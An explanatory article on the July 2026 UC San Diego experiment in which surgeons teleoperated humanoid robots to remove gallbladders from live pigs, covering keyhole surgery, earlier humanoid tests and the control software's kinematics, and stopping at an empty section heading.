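# Gallbladder Removal in Live Pigs by Surgeon-Controlled Humanoid Robots (July 2026)

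## Keyhole surgery, surgical robots and the July 2026 experiment in outline

On 8 July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that they had removed the gallbladders of two live, anaesthetised pigs with humanoid robots. A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with a head, two arms and two legs. The team used the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. A surgeon at a console directed the robot's arms throughout, and the robot chose none of the surgical actions. In the university's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the researchers call the work a world first and a proof of concept. They hope it will lead to much cheaper robotic surgery that can be performed in rural areas, on battlefields and in space, and eventually to an autonomous surgical assistant.

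### The team

Michael Yip's laboratory in the university's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering did the engineering. Four of the authors are surgeons. Shanglei Liu is an assistant professor of surgery, and Nikita Thareja is a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. Garth Jacobsen is chief of minimally invasive surgery at the university, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026). Ryan Broderick is interim director of the Center for the Future of Surgery, the university's training and research centre, which provided the operating rooms.

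One senior surgeon sat at the console for both pig operations, but published accounts differ on who it was. Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, names Broderick, and a photograph released with UC San Diego's announcement shows Broderick at the controls during a gallbladder removal. The announcement's text says Liu operated the robot "during the study", which may refer to other tests. Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, reports two surgeons at the controls.

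Liu told Cockerill that the project took nine months from conception to surgery, while the first robotic surgery platform took several decades to reach live operations in pigs. Liu expects later improvements to come faster too. Nine months is impressive, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier platform, because much of the technology that took decades to develop the first time was already available. The team bought its robot and surgical instruments ready-made, and its console used a type of hand controller that already existed for the da Vinci, the best-known dedicated surgical robot.

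Three authors declared outside interests, but none declared a tie to Unitree. Broderick consults for the medical device companies Stryker, Johnson & Johnson MedTech and DistalMotion. Yip runs a consulting firm and is a co-founder and board member of Channel Robotics. Liu is principal investigator of a trial called Alume at the university.

### Operating through ports

In open surgery, the surgeon makes a long incision and works with both hands inside it. Keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, uses a few small incisions instead, usually 5 to 10 mm across according to *A Fully 3D-Printed Steerable Instrument for Minimally Invasive Surgery*. The surgeon puts a port, also called a trocar, into each incision. A port is a tube through which an instrument enters the abdomen. One port takes a camera, and the others take long, thin tools with a handle at one end and a grasper, scissors or a cautery hook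 at the other. Patients have smaller scars, less pain and a shorter hospital stay than with open surgery, but the operation is harder for the surgeon.

Most of the difficulty comes from the port, where the instrument's shaft passes through a small hole in the skin and muscle. The shaft can tilt, slide in and out, and spin on its axis, but it must not move sideways at the hole, because that would drag on the abdominal wall and might tear it. The instrument therefore has to turn about a single pivot point at the port, which engineers call the remote centre of motion.

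A rigid object in free space has six degrees of freedom, because it can shift along three axes and rotate about three. The port takes away the two sideways shifts and leaves four. With a straight tool, the surgeon can still reach any spot within range, but only along the line from the port to that spot, and so cannot choose the angle of approach. Wrists matter so much in surgical robotics because a joint near the tip that bends in two directions lets the surgeon choose the angle again.

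The pivot also reverses the surgeon's movements. The instrument behaves like a see-saw, so to send the tip left the hand must go right, and to raise the tip the hand must drop. Surgeons call this the fulcrum effect. It changes in size as well, as *A Review of Equine Laparoscopy* explains for operations on horses: with most of the shaft inside the body a slight movement of the handle swings the tip a long way, and with little of it inside the handle must move far to shift the tip at all. For small tilts the rule is simple:

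tip movement = hand movement × (length inside ÷ length outside), in the opposite direction.

If a tool has a 30 cm shaft with 20 cm of it inside the abdomen, moving the hand 1 cm to the right moves the tip 2 cm to the left. If the surgeon pulls the tool back until only 10 cm is inside, the same hand movement moves the tip 0.5 cm. The surgeon has to adjust for this changing ratio while watching a usually two-dimensional image on a screen. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* (Agarwal, Ang and Wong, 2026) lists the reversed movement, the instruments' lack of a wrist and the loss of depth among the reasons keyhole surgery is mentally tiring.

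A trained person keeps the pivot in place by eye and feel. A robot needs either a frame that fixes the pivot mechanically or software that continuously calculates where the arm must go so that the shaft still passes through the port. The port also moves slightly as the abdomen rises and falls with each breath.

### Removing a gallbladder, step by step

The gallbladder is a small sac on the underside of the liver that stores bile. A narrow tube called the cystic duct connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. People can live without a gallbladder, and surgeons usually remove one because gallstones have made it painful or inflamed. The operation is called a cholecystectomy.

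Mannam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Versus Open Cholecystectomy in Acute Cholecystitis*, describe the usual keyhole operation. The surgeon makes an opening near the navel, inflates the abdomen with gas to a pressure of 15 mmHg to make room, and puts in the camera. The team tilts the table so the patient's head and right side are higher, and the surgeon places three more ports below the ribs.

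The next step is retraction, in which one grasper pulls the far end of the gallbladder up towards the patient's right shoulder and a second holds the neck. In most operating rooms, the bedside assistant has to maintain this tension for much of the operation. The assistant also holds the camera and, when a robot is in use, changes its tools.

The surgeon then dissects the hepatocystic triangle, the small area bounded by the cystic duct, the liver's lower edge and the duct that drains the liver. Fat and fibrous tissue hide the cystic duct and artery there. The surgeon clears this tissue away with a cautery hook and blunt strokes, swinging the neck of the gallbladder from side to side to work on both faces of the triangle.

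What follows is a check. Before cutting anything the surgeon must obtain the critical view of safety, for which SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, guidance from a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, sets three conditions:

- The triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lowest third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

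If all three hold, the two structures are the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The guidance recommends pausing at this point to avoid clipping or cutting the main bile duct by mistake. Bile duct injuries occur in about 3 of every 1,000 operations and can change a patient's life. In *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury* (Peregrin, 2025), the surgeon L. Michael Brunt says that videos of such injuries look much alike, with the surgeon misreading the anatomy and never obtaining the critical view. Steadier instruments do not prevent that mistake. In San Diego a human surgeon interpreted the anatomy, so the experiment tested how well the robot could handle the instruments under the surgeon's control.

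With the view confirmed, the surgeon closes the duct and the artery with small clips, normally two on the side that stays in the body and one on the side that comes out, and cuts each one between the clips. In the pig operations, people did this step with ordinary hand-held tools because the team had no clip applier that the robot could use. The surgeon then peels the gallbladder off the liver, its only remaining attachment, checks for bleeding and leaking bile, and removes it through one of the ports, typically in a bag.

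US surgeons perform between 750,000 and 1 million of these operations a year, by Peregrin's figures, and every general surgeon learns the procedure, which makes it a convenient benchmark. In *Beyond da Vinci* (Oitzman, 2026), Yip said the team chose it because it is common, requires fine dissection with wristed tools and gives a good indication of how a surgeon is performing. The roboticist Axel Krieger used the same operation to test an autonomous robot, concentrating on the clipping and cutting. He told Science Friday, a US radio programme, that this part needs great precision and that the anatomy varies even between healthy pigs.

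Pigs are a common but imperfect substitute for human patients in keyhole surgery. According to *KeyLoop retractor for global gasless laparoscopy*, a pig's gallbladder lies largely within the liver and sticks to it tightly, so peeling it off at the end carries a higher risk of puncture or bleeding. The same study describes the duct and artery as much easier to dissect than a person's because they are longer and free of surrounding fat and inflammation. *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* instead reports that surgeons assessing trainees found the pig's duct and artery so closely bound that they told the trainees not to separate them. A healthy pig also lacks the inflammation that makes the worst human cases dangerous, so success in pigs is better evidence about handling tissue than about coping with a diseased gallbladder.

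### Dedicated surgical robots and humanoids

A dedicated surgical robot is a machine built only for surgery. The da Vinci, from the US company Intuitive Surgical, dominates the field. US regulators approved it in 2000, and hospitals worldwide now have more than 8,600 of them, according to *Robotic-Assisted Surgery for Colorectal Cancer Treatment in 2026*. Each da Vinci has three main parts: a console for the surgeon, a cart beside the patient that carries several robotic arms, and a second cart for imaging equipment.

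The surgeon sits at the console, looks into a three-dimensional view from the camera, and holds a controller in each hand. Sensors track the controllers' position, a computer converts it into commands, and motors in the arms move the instruments to match. The computer also undoes the see-saw reversal, so the tip goes left when the hand goes left. It can scale movements down, so that a few centimetres at the hand become a few millimetres at the tip, and it filters out tremor. Foot pedals switch control from one arm to another. When the surgeon's hands reach the end of their comfortable range, a clutch briefly disconnects the controllers from the instruments so the surgeon can move them back to the middle, much as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier generations of the machine gave the surgeon no sense of touch, so users had to judge force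 by watching the tissue give way.

The da Vinci hardware features that matter most for a comparison with a humanoid are the motor-driven wrists at the tips of its instruments and the arm structure that holds each pivot point fixed. Once staff have lined up the pivot point with the port, the instrument's shaft keeps turning about it however the surgeon moves. Researchers experimenting with the design often use the research da Vinci, or dVRK, which *A multimodal virtual vision platform as a next-generation vision system* describes as an open-source platform based on the first-generation machine.

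A G1 has neither feature. Unitree built it to move about and handle things in places made for people, and the case for using it in surgery is that it could do several jobs. A robot shaped roughly like a person can stand where an assistant stands, and between operations it might fetch tools or clean the room. UC San Diego puts the G1's weight at 60 pounds (27 kg), against about 1,800 pounds (820 kg) for a dedicated system. The drawback of a general-purpose robot is that it must work much as a human surgeon does. The San Diego team gave it wristed hand-held instruments, which are manual keyhole tools whose tips bend when the user's wrist bends, and built adapters so that it could grip them. Software had to supply the pivot point, which is built into the frame of a da Vinci.

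### Who controls the robot, and from where

Press coverage of surgical robots often confuses teleoperation, telesurgery and autonomy. In teleoperation, a person directs the robot's movements from a console, which may be nearby or far away. Telesurgery is teleoperated surgery in which the surgeon and the patient are at different sites. An autonomous robot chooses and carries out surgical actions itself, with or without human supervision.

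The July 2026 operations were entirely teleoperated, with surgeons controlling every movement from a console beside the operating table, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. The American College of Surgeons referred to "a remote surgeon", which is accurate about the controls but wrongly suggests that the surgeon was far away. Ordinary da Vinci operations are teleoperated in the same sense, and Intuitive Surgical tells patients that "Robots don't perform surgery" in *About da Vinci Systems*.

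The team's leaders differ on how precise the humanoid is as a surgical instrument. Liu told UC San Diego that a procedure through the humanoid is "just as precise" as one through a dedicated surgical robot. Yip told Oitzman that it will not be as accurate as a da Vinci, though it was accurate enough to finish the job. Bench measurements of reach, delay and error can test these statements, as can practice tasks in which the same people use a humanoid, a da Vinci and hand-held tools in turn. The animal operations add breathing and bleeding, but there were only two. Evidence on cost and patients' outcomes has to come from hospital records of dedicated robots, since the San Diego team has reported operations only on pigs, and the American College of Surgeons relays the team's view that clinical use is years away. Evidence on remote surgery comes from field trials of other machines, in which surgeon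 and patient were far apart.

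## Earlier tests of humanoid robots on mannequins, practice boxes and a cadaver

Yip's laboratory tried the G1 on simpler medical tasks before giving it keyhole tools. Its first tests, published in March 2025, used mannequins and training models. A system for keyhole surgery followed in October 2025. In February 2026 a separate group at Johns Hopkins University reported that a G1 had held the camera during an operation on a cadaver.

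### Seven procedures on mannequins

Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoids in Hospitals*, tested a teleoperated G1 on seven tasks: listening to the heart and lungs with a stethoscope, feeling a pregnant abdomen for the baby's position, squeezing a ventilation bag, putting a breathing tube down the throat, cutting an opening in the neck for a breathing tube, guiding a needle by ultrasound, and placing a stitch. None of the operators was a clinician.

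The robot had multi-fingered hands. Trackers followed the operator's hands while cameras recorded the fingers, and software matched their pose to the closest of several preset grips suited to the tools. Foot pedals worked as a clutch. For delicate contact, the operator could switch on impedance control, which makes the arm give way like a spring when it meets resistance instead of forcing its way to the commanded position. The software estimated the contact force from the load on the arm's joints, but the operator could not feel it.

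The robot did best at ventilation. One hand presses a mask over the patient's face while another squeezes a bag of air, and an adult needs 400 to 600 ml every five or six seconds. When the robot did both jobs, 13 of 15 breaths fell within that range. When it squeezed the bag with both hands and a person held the mask, 14 of 15 did. Three people delivered the right volume in 93%, 53% and 80% of breaths, and squeezed slightly too often. Atar and colleagues conclude that the robot is more consistent than people. That is fair for timing, but the best of the three people matched the robot's best result for volume. Squeezing a bag is a repetitive movement that engineers can program directly. Keeping the mask sealed against the face was harder, and the robot struggled to do it when working alone.

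The G1 could not pull hard enough to place a breathing tube without help. To see the windpipe, a doctor lifts the jaw and tongue with a metal blade, which takes about 44 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 4.5 kg. A person had to help the robot lift, and the robot then placed the tube on its own.

The robot did worse at cutting into the neck. In ten trials, it made an opening longer than 2 cm three times, made a shorter one four times, and damaged tissue it should have left alone three times. The robot took an average of 18 seconds to put the tip of a tube into a prepared opening, but it lacked the strength and dexterity to push the tube all the way in.

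The needle tasks come closest to surgery. In the ultrasound task, the operator used one robot hand to hold the probe and the other to steer a needle into a vessel inside a block of artificial tissue. The needle reached the vessel directly in 9 of 20 attempts and after a correction in another 5. In the remaining 6, the tip never appeared on the screen. Atar and colleagues compared this 70% success rate with figures from two other studies, 36% for untrained medical students and 90% for experienced anaesthetists. The anaesthetists were working on children whose veins were hard to reach. Their task was probably harder than the robot's, so the robot probably trails a skilled doctor by more than 20 percentage points.

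Stitching succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts. The operator had to use a clamp to push a curved needle through a practice pad, let go, grip the point on the far side and pull the needle out. The first step failed half the time, mainly because the needle turned in the clamp as it went through the pad, where the operator could not see it well. An earlier system with a purpose-built needle guide succeeded in 86% of attempts and took 112 seconds per stitch, compared with 141 for the humanoid.

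The physical examinations had two smaller problems. The stethoscope picked up the robot's own vibrations, which partly masked the sounds from the body. The abdominal examination depends on pressure readings from the thumb and fingers together, and the shape of the robot's hands made these hard to get.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the robot, because the operators had no medical training and a surgeon might have stitched better with the same machine. Practice would not have fixed the robot's lack of force, though, and surgeons complained about its strength again after the pig operations.

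In a July 2025 *Science Robotics* article, summarised in UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now*, Yip nonetheless saw a place for such robots in the operating room. Yip proposed starting with assistants' jobs, such as holding a camera or an ultrasound probe and handing over instruments. These jobs are common, tiring and fairly low in risk, but no hospital could justify buying a separate machine for each one. Yip also argued that a robot with arms and hands could benefit from the AI models that companies are training for industrial humanoids. The laboratory's next published system moved directly to a more ambitious job, in which the robot handled the surgeon's own instruments.

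### Rings and pegs in a practice box

In *LapSurgie*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a mount that fixes a wristed hand-held instrument to the robot's hand. A small motor opens and closes the jaws, so the robot's fingers no longer had to work the tool. The operator used two hand controllers from the research da Vinci and watched through a stereo headset. The study also introduced the control software that the team later used on pigs.

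Twelve novices and two surgeons took part. Each used the humanoid, the research da Vinci, and the wristed hand-held instruments without a robot, in random order. The task was to lift a rubber ring off a peg with one instrument, pass it to the other instrument, put it on the opposite peg, and repeat with a second ring. Participants had about five minutes to get used to each system, then did two practice runs and eight scored trials.

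The score added up penalties for mistakes: 2 points for a failed pick-up or for stretching a ring on a peg, 3 for a collision or for knocking one of the straws that propped up the rings, 4 for stretching a ring during the hand-over, and 5 for dropping it. The averages per trial in the paper's first version were:

| Group | System | Penalty points | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (12) | Hand-held instruments | 8.2 | 78 |
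| | Humanoid | 5.8 | 100 |
| | Research da Vinci | 5.1 | 46 |
| Surgeons (2) | Hand-held instruments | 4.5 | 48 |
| | Humanoid | 2.6 | 71 |
| | Research da Vinci | 3.6 | 39 |

Novices took more than twice as long with the humanoid as with the research da Vinci, a difference far too large to put down to chance. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Liang and colleagues conclude that the humanoid significantly outperformed manual operation, but their own test for novices gives a p-value of 0.13, meaning that if the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in eight. The surgeons made their fewest errors on the humanoid, but there were only two of them, too few to support a firm conclusion.

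The similar scores for the humanoid and the research da Vinci also depend heavily on counting collisions. Over the eight trials, participants averaged 3.7 collisions with the humanoid and 8.2 with the research da Vinci. With the humanoid, they dropped about three times as many rings, stretched nearly four times as many on the pegs and failed more pick-ups. Applying every penalty except the one for collisions to the published counts gives the humanoid a penalty total about twice the research da Vinci's. The team had good reason to count collisions, which matter in surgery, but participants may have had fewer with the humanoid partly because they moved more slowly with it.

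Another weakness of the manual comparison is that participants used the same kind of wristed instrument that the robot held, which the paper describes as very difficult to use without extensive training. Novices had five minutes and two practice runs. The results therefore compare the humanoid with untrained people using an awkward tool, and don't show how it would compare with an experienced surgeon using ordinary straight instruments.

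In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated the humanoid as less mentally and physically tiring than working the instruments by hand, but slightly more tiring than the research da Vinci. Their main complaints about the humanoid, compared with the research da Vinci, were delay and lower precision. The task was easier in the practice box than it would be in surgery, because the ports stayed still and there was no tissue to tear or bleed.

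Much of this evidence reappears in the paper on the pig operations, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026). It reports a ring task with the same layout and penalties, again with 12 novices but now with six surgeons. The novice results have the same averages, spreads and p-values as those in a revised version of *LapSurgie*, so they almost certainly come from the same people and trials. However, the later paper does not cite *LapSurgie*, and it reports six trials per participant where the earlier one reports eight. Reusing the data is reasonable if the second paper is meant as the fuller account, but the two sets of novice results should not count as independent findings. The new evidence in the ring task comes from the added surgeons, and a separate peg task adds a comparison with a commercial da Vinci.

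### Holding the camera for a surgeon

The Johns Hopkins group tested the assistant's role that Yip had proposed. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) had a G1 hold the camera while an ear, nose and throat surgeon performed a sphenoidectomy on a cadaver. In this operation the surgeon works through the nose to open the sphenoid sinus, an air-filled space deep in the skull. The camera must share the narrow passage with the surgeon's instruments.

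The team secured the robot to a chair so that its legs and trunk could not move, and fixed a standard rigid endoscope to its right arm with a 3D-printed adapter. A trained researcher wearing a mixed-reality headset moved the arm with hand-held controllers. The researcher had practised guiding the endoscope both by hand and through the robot. The researcher brought the camera to the sinus, held it still while the surgeon removed tissue, then moved it to show the newly exposed area. The surgeon, who had more than 15 years' experience of sinus surgery, completed the procedure and then gave an interview of about half an hour.

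The surgeon was pleased that the picture stayed steady, with no drift or tremor while the tissue was removed. Overall, the robot did "better than what I expected, but nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant. Machines have an advantage in steadiness because people get tired when they hold a camera still, but dedicated camera-holding robots already offer this benefit, so the result does not by itself justify using a humanoid.

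The surgeon's most serious complaint was that the endoscope at times pressed too hard on the surrounding tissue. The surgeon could see the pressure distorting the picture and warned that it would put a live patient at risk. A human assistant feels the pressure and eases off, but the researcher at the controls had no such feedback, and neither did the operators in the San Diego mannequin tests. Cho and colleagues could not tell whether the main cause was the robot, the controls or the researcher's inexperience.

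The robot also got in the surgeon's way because it held the endoscope in the middle of the passage. Assistants normally keep it at the edge to leave room for the surgeon's instruments. A different mount or angle of approach might solve this, though Cho and colleagues accept that a humanoid may never shift around as easily as a person.

The surgeon most wanted "an elegant way to abort the operation". The robot would have to warn of a coming fault and withdraw from the patient in a controlled way, because a robot that freezes with an endoscope deep in someone's nose is itself dangerous. The surgeon also wanted no erratic movements. Surgeons give directions relative to the patient's body, so the surgeon and the researcher had to agree on a common language before they could work together smoothly.

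For the near future, the surgeon was more interested in having a robot pass instruments or carry out routine endoscopic examinations by itself, possibly at remote sites. The surgeon also expected a humanoid to fit easily into a team already built around people.

The cadaver study shows that a G1 can hold a usable view in a narrow space long enough to finish a procedure, which nobody had reported before. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the humanoid form can meet the physical demands of surgical assistance. One operation on one cadaver is weak evidence for that, especially since the surgeon found the force control inadequate and the robot's position obstructive. The study had no human camera holder for comparison and reported no measurements of force or steadiness.

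### What was first in July 2026

The San Diego work was not the first published study in which a humanoid helped with a surgical procedure, because the Johns Hopkins study was published earlier. But the Johns Hopkins robot only held the camera during an operation on a cadaver, while the San Diego humanoid held the instruments that dissected and removed tissue from a live animal.

Careful descriptions of the July result reflect these earlier tests. Liang, Thareja and colleagues describe it as the first use of a humanoid robot system to perform standard keyhole gallbladder removals in live pigs. The American College of Surgeons calls it the first successful use of teleoperated humanoids for minimally invasive surgery in live preclinical models, meaning laboratory animals. The Next Web more broadly calls it the first surgery by humanoid robots on living subjects, while ABC News' *Humanoid robots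 make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) mentions only pigs. All four descriptions are defensible. The operations were complete procedures, although people placed the ports and did the clipping.

Other claims are overstated. The Fox News headline *Humanoid robot surgeons perform first-ever remote surgery, raising AI privacy concerns* is wrong because the surgeons were beside the operating table, and remote surgery had been done before. *LapSurgie* cites a 2005 account of a remote surgical service for a rural community. The operation was also not the first teleoperated surgery, since every da Vinci operation is teleoperated, or the first robotic surgery on a live animal. The Chinese University of Hong Kong had already announced, in a press release by CUHK (2025), that its purpose-built surgical robot had automated several tasks on a live animal.

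UC San Diego's announcement also conflicts with the scientific paper in saying that two humanoids, working side by side, performed the second operation. According to the paper, a second humanoid held the camera and retracted tissue for a short time in the first operation, and a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both. The paper therefore shows that two humanoids can share part of an operation, but the team has not yet reported one in which they worked together throughout.

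By December 2026, no claim of an earlier operation on a live animal with a humanoid robot had appeared in English-language sources, though an earlier report may exist in Chinese.

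## How the surgeon's hand movements reached the instruments

During the pig operations, the surgeon moved two handles at a console, and the robot moved the grips of two hand-held keyhole tools to match. The tools had no motors to steer the tip, so software calculated the robot's wrist position that would put the tip where the surgeon wanted it while the shaft passed through the port.

### From the console to the robot's wrist

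The console stands on a light mobile platform and has two hand controllers, a foot pedal, a stereo headset and the computer that runs the control software. The controllers are the same research da Vinci type used in the practice-box tests. Each is a small jointed arm that records the hand's position, its angle and how far the surgeon has pinched the fingers together. The headset, a commercial GOOVIS G3 Max, shows each eye a separate picture from a two-lens keyhole camera so the surgeon can judge depth.

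Suppose the surgeon wants to move the right-hand tool 6 mm to the left. The surgeon uses the foot pedal to connect the controllers to the robot, then moves their right hand to the left. The software scales this movement to set a target position and orientation for the tool's tip. Liang and colleagues do not give the scale, but at half scale the hand would have to move 12 mm. The software then converts the target into a position and orientation for the robot's wrist, and motors in the arm turn the joints to reach it. Commands travel between the console and the robot through ROS2, an open-source framework that lets a robot's separate programs exchange messages over a network. In bench testing, the robot's hand moved about 156 milliseconds after the operator's.

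The software also needs the camera's orientation so that moving a control left moves the instrument left on the screen. In *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a second robot arm held the camera, so the arm's joint angles gave the camera's orientation. In the pig operations, a person held the camera most of the time, and Liang and colleagues do not describe any way of tracking it. Without tracking, twisting the camera by 30 degrees would put the surgeon's controls 30 degrees out of line with the picture.

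### A hand-held tool with its own wrist

The instruments were ArtiSential tools from the South Korean company LivsMed, which introduced them in 2019. *Early experience with the ARTISENTIAL® articulated instruments in laparoscopic low anterior resection* (Darwich, Abuassi and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. Pulleys, cables and joints connect the grip to a two-jointed tip at the far end of the shaft. When a user bends their wrist up, down or sideways, the grip bends relative to the shaft, and the cables bend the tip the same way. Turning the grip turns the tip, and a ring for the fingers opens and closes the jaws.

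In *Bimanual Use of Articulating Laparoscopic Instruments (ArtiSential) in Pediatric Surgery*, Kaisyakuji, Ono and colleagues (2026) count seven degrees of freedom in the ArtiSential instrument, which they consider comparable to a da Vinci instrument. Four come from moving the instrument through the port, two from its bending tip, and one from opening and closing its jaws.

*Surgeon-Powered Robotics in Thoracic Surgery* explains that the tip of these tools follows the surgeon's wrist but moves in the opposite direction to the surgeon's arm. People find this awkward. Arm movements are reversed because the shaft still turns about the port, so Darwich and colleagues' statement that the design basically eliminates the see-saw effect of keyhole surgery is true only of wrist movements. Kaisyakuji and colleagues needed about two hours of grasping practice and four hours of stitching practice before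 they operated on three children with one of these tools in each hand. The San Diego software removed this particular difficulty because the surgeon specified what the tip should do and the software worked out the combination of arm and wrist movements.

As in the practice-box tests, a mount fixed the unmodified tool to the robot's hand, and a small motor worked the jaws. The motor, a servomotor that turns to a commanded angle, moved mechanical fingers in the tool's finger holes, closing the jaws as the surgeon pinched the controller. The robot's wrist bent the grip as a surgeon's wrist would. The jaws opened to 45 degrees in the version the team describes for the pig study, compared with 60 degrees in Liang and colleagues' *LapSurgie*. The team does not explain the change.

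It is not entirely clear which ArtiSential tools the robot used in the pigs. The methods section lists the bipolar fenestrated forceps, a grasper that can also seal tissue with an electric current. This type of tool has a shaft 8 mm wide, according to a clearance file from the US medical device regulator, FDA (2023), but three of the four ports in the pigs were only 5 mm wide. If those port sizes are right, at least one of the robot's two tools must have been a narrower model. LivsMed makes 5 mm versions, which Kaisyakuji and colleagues used on the children.

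### Locating the port

Before each operation, the team attached small boards with ArUco markers to the ports. These markers are black-and-white squares that work like simplified QR codes. A camera in the robot's head photographed them, and the software calculated each marker's distance and tilt from its known size and how large and slanted it looked in the picture. The software then used the distance and tilt to calculate the position of the pivot point relative to the robot's torso.

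Control was highly sensitive to errors in this step, especially in the angle. One likely reason is that the pivot point lies some distance from the marker. If they are 5 cm apart, a 2-degree error in the marker's tilt puts the pivot point nearly 2 mm off.

### Working back from the tip to the wrist

The surgeon's target for the instrument tip has six values, three for position and three for orientation. A straight, rigid tool passing through the port could move in only four ways. The ArtiSential handle has two joints that let the shaft line up with the port, so the robot's wrist can still move in all six. This gives the robot just enough freedom to meet the target, within the limits of its reach and the tool's joints.

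Liang and colleagues start with a forward model, which calculates the tip position from a known wrist position. It uses the following quantities, with every position measured from the robot's torso.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_grip | Position of the first handle joint, on the part the robot holds ("handle 1" in the papers) |
| x_handle | Position of the second handle joint, where the shaft begins ("handle 2") |
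| x_port | Position of the pivot point |
| x_tip | Position of the tool's tip |
| l₁₂ | Distance between the two handle joints |
| l₀ | Distance from x_handle to the port |
| l₁ | Distance from x_handle to the tip |
| θ₁, θ₂ | Angles by which the handle bends away from straight, in two perpendicular directions |
| θ₃, θ₄ | Matching angles by which the tip bends |
| k | Gearing between handle and tip, equal to 2 |

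The calculation then goes as follows:

1. **Find the grip.** The angles of the arm's joints give the position and orientation of the robot's wrist. The mount holds the grip rigidly, so a fixed offset gives x_grip.

2. **Find the second handle joint.** It lies on the side of the grip away from the port: x_handle = x_grip − l₁₂ × u. Here u is an arrow of length 1 that points from the grip towards the port, flattened into the plane in which the first joint lets the handle swing.

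3. **Find the handle angles.** The grip, the second joint and the port form a triangle. If d is the distance from the grip to the port, the law of cosines gives cos θ₁ = (l₁₂² + l₀² − d²) ÷ (2 × l₁₂ × l₀). The angle is zero when the three points are in line. θ₂ is the angle between the direction in which the grip points and the line from x_handle to x_grip. Both formulas give only the size of a bend, so the software adds a plus or minus sign to show its direction.

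4. **Find the tip angles.** These are θ₃ = k × θ₁ and θ₄ = k × θ₂. With k = 2, bending the handle by 20 degrees bends the tip by 40.

5. **Find the tip's position.** Start at the second handle joint, go to the port, and carry on in a straight line to the end of the shaft: x_tip = x_handle + (l₁ ÷ l₀) × (x_port − x_handle).

6. **Find the tip's orientation.** This is R_tip = R_grip × R(−θ₂) × R(−θ₁) × R(θ₃) × R(θ₄). R_grip is the grip's orientation, and each other R is a rotation by the angle in brackets. The first two rotations undo the bends in the handle, which gives the direction of the shaft, and the last two add the bends at the tip.

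The factor of 2 agrees with other descriptions of the tool. The team limits each handle angle to 45 degrees, which corresponds to 90 degrees at the tip. The FDA file gives a range of at least 80 degrees in each direction, and Darwich and colleagues used the forceps bent at 90 degrees during surgery.

Liang and colleagues say they measured the length l₀ on the tool, but it changes whenever the shaft slides in or out. The software could recalculate l₀, because step 2 finds x_handle without it, but they do not say whether it did. The formula in step 5 also treats the shaft as straight up to x_tip, so x_tip is really the base of the bending part. On the tools that Kaisyakuji and colleagues used, the jaws end 3 cm beyond the bending joint. A 30-degree bend therefore moves the ends of the jaws 1.5 cm sideways, so an error in orientation also puts the jaws in the wrong place.

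During surgery the software has to solve the reverse problem, because it has a target for the tip and needs a position for the wrist. It does this by searching. It tries a position and orientation for the grip, runs the model forwards, checks how far the tip is from the target, and adjusts the grip to reduce the miss. The search looks for the lowest value of

cost = w_t² × (distance from tip to target)² + (angle between tip and target)² + w_a² × (e₁² + e₂²).

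The quantities e₁ and e₂ are the amounts by which θ₁ and θ₂ exceed the 45-degree limit, or zero for an angle within it. The weights w_t and w_a set how much position errors and excessive bends count relative to orientation errors. Liang and colleagues do not give the values of these weights.

The search method, called Trust-Region Reflective, replaces the function being minimized with a simpler approximation near the current guess and takes the best step within a small region where the approximation should hold. The region can grow if the step works as well as predicted; otherwise it shrinks and the software tries again. Once the search settles on a grip position, another fixed offset gives the wrist position, and the software then calculates the arm's joint angles.

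The 45-degree limit on the handle's bend works as a penalty, so the search can exceed it slightly. If the surgeon asked for a 100-degree bend at the tip, the handle would have to bend by 50 degrees. The search would instead return a position with the handle slightly over its limit and the tip slightly off target. The tool would no longer seem to the surgeon to follow the hand exactly.

### A worked example

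Take a tool with 25 cm between the handle joint and the port (l₀) and 40 cm between the handle joint and the tip (l₁), which leaves 15 cm inside the body. These lengths are illustrative, though one of the shafts in the FDA file is 38 cm long. Since 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6, the formula for the tip's position becomes

x_tip = 1.6 × x_port − 0.6 × x_handle.

If the port stays still, moving the handle 10 mm to the right moves the tip 6 mm to the left. The robot therefore has to move the handle this way to produce the tip movement the surgeon wanted earlier.

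If the handle stays still but the software's estimate of the port's position is 5 mm too far to one side, the calculated tip position shifts by 1.6 × 5 = 8 mm. The calculated direction of the shaft also turns by about 1 degree, which changes the calculated bend at the tip by about 2 degrees.

Both effects on the tip's position grow as the tool goes deeper:

| Length outside (l₀) | Length inside | Tip movement when the handle moves 10 mm | Shift in calculated tip from a 5 mm port error |
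|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 10 cm | 3.3 mm | 6.7 mm |
| 25 cm | 15 cm | 6 mm | 8 mm |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 10 mm | 10 mm |

A constant error in the port's estimated position does limited harm, because the surgeon steers by the picture and the tool still moves in roughly the right direction by roughly the right amount. A sudden change in the error is more dangerous. If the software's estimate jumps 5 mm to the right although the port has not moved, the calculated tip position is now 8 mm to the right of its target. The software moves the handle about 13 mm to the right to correct this, and the real tip moves 8 mm to the left while the surgeon's hand is still.

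### Breathing, drift and the filter

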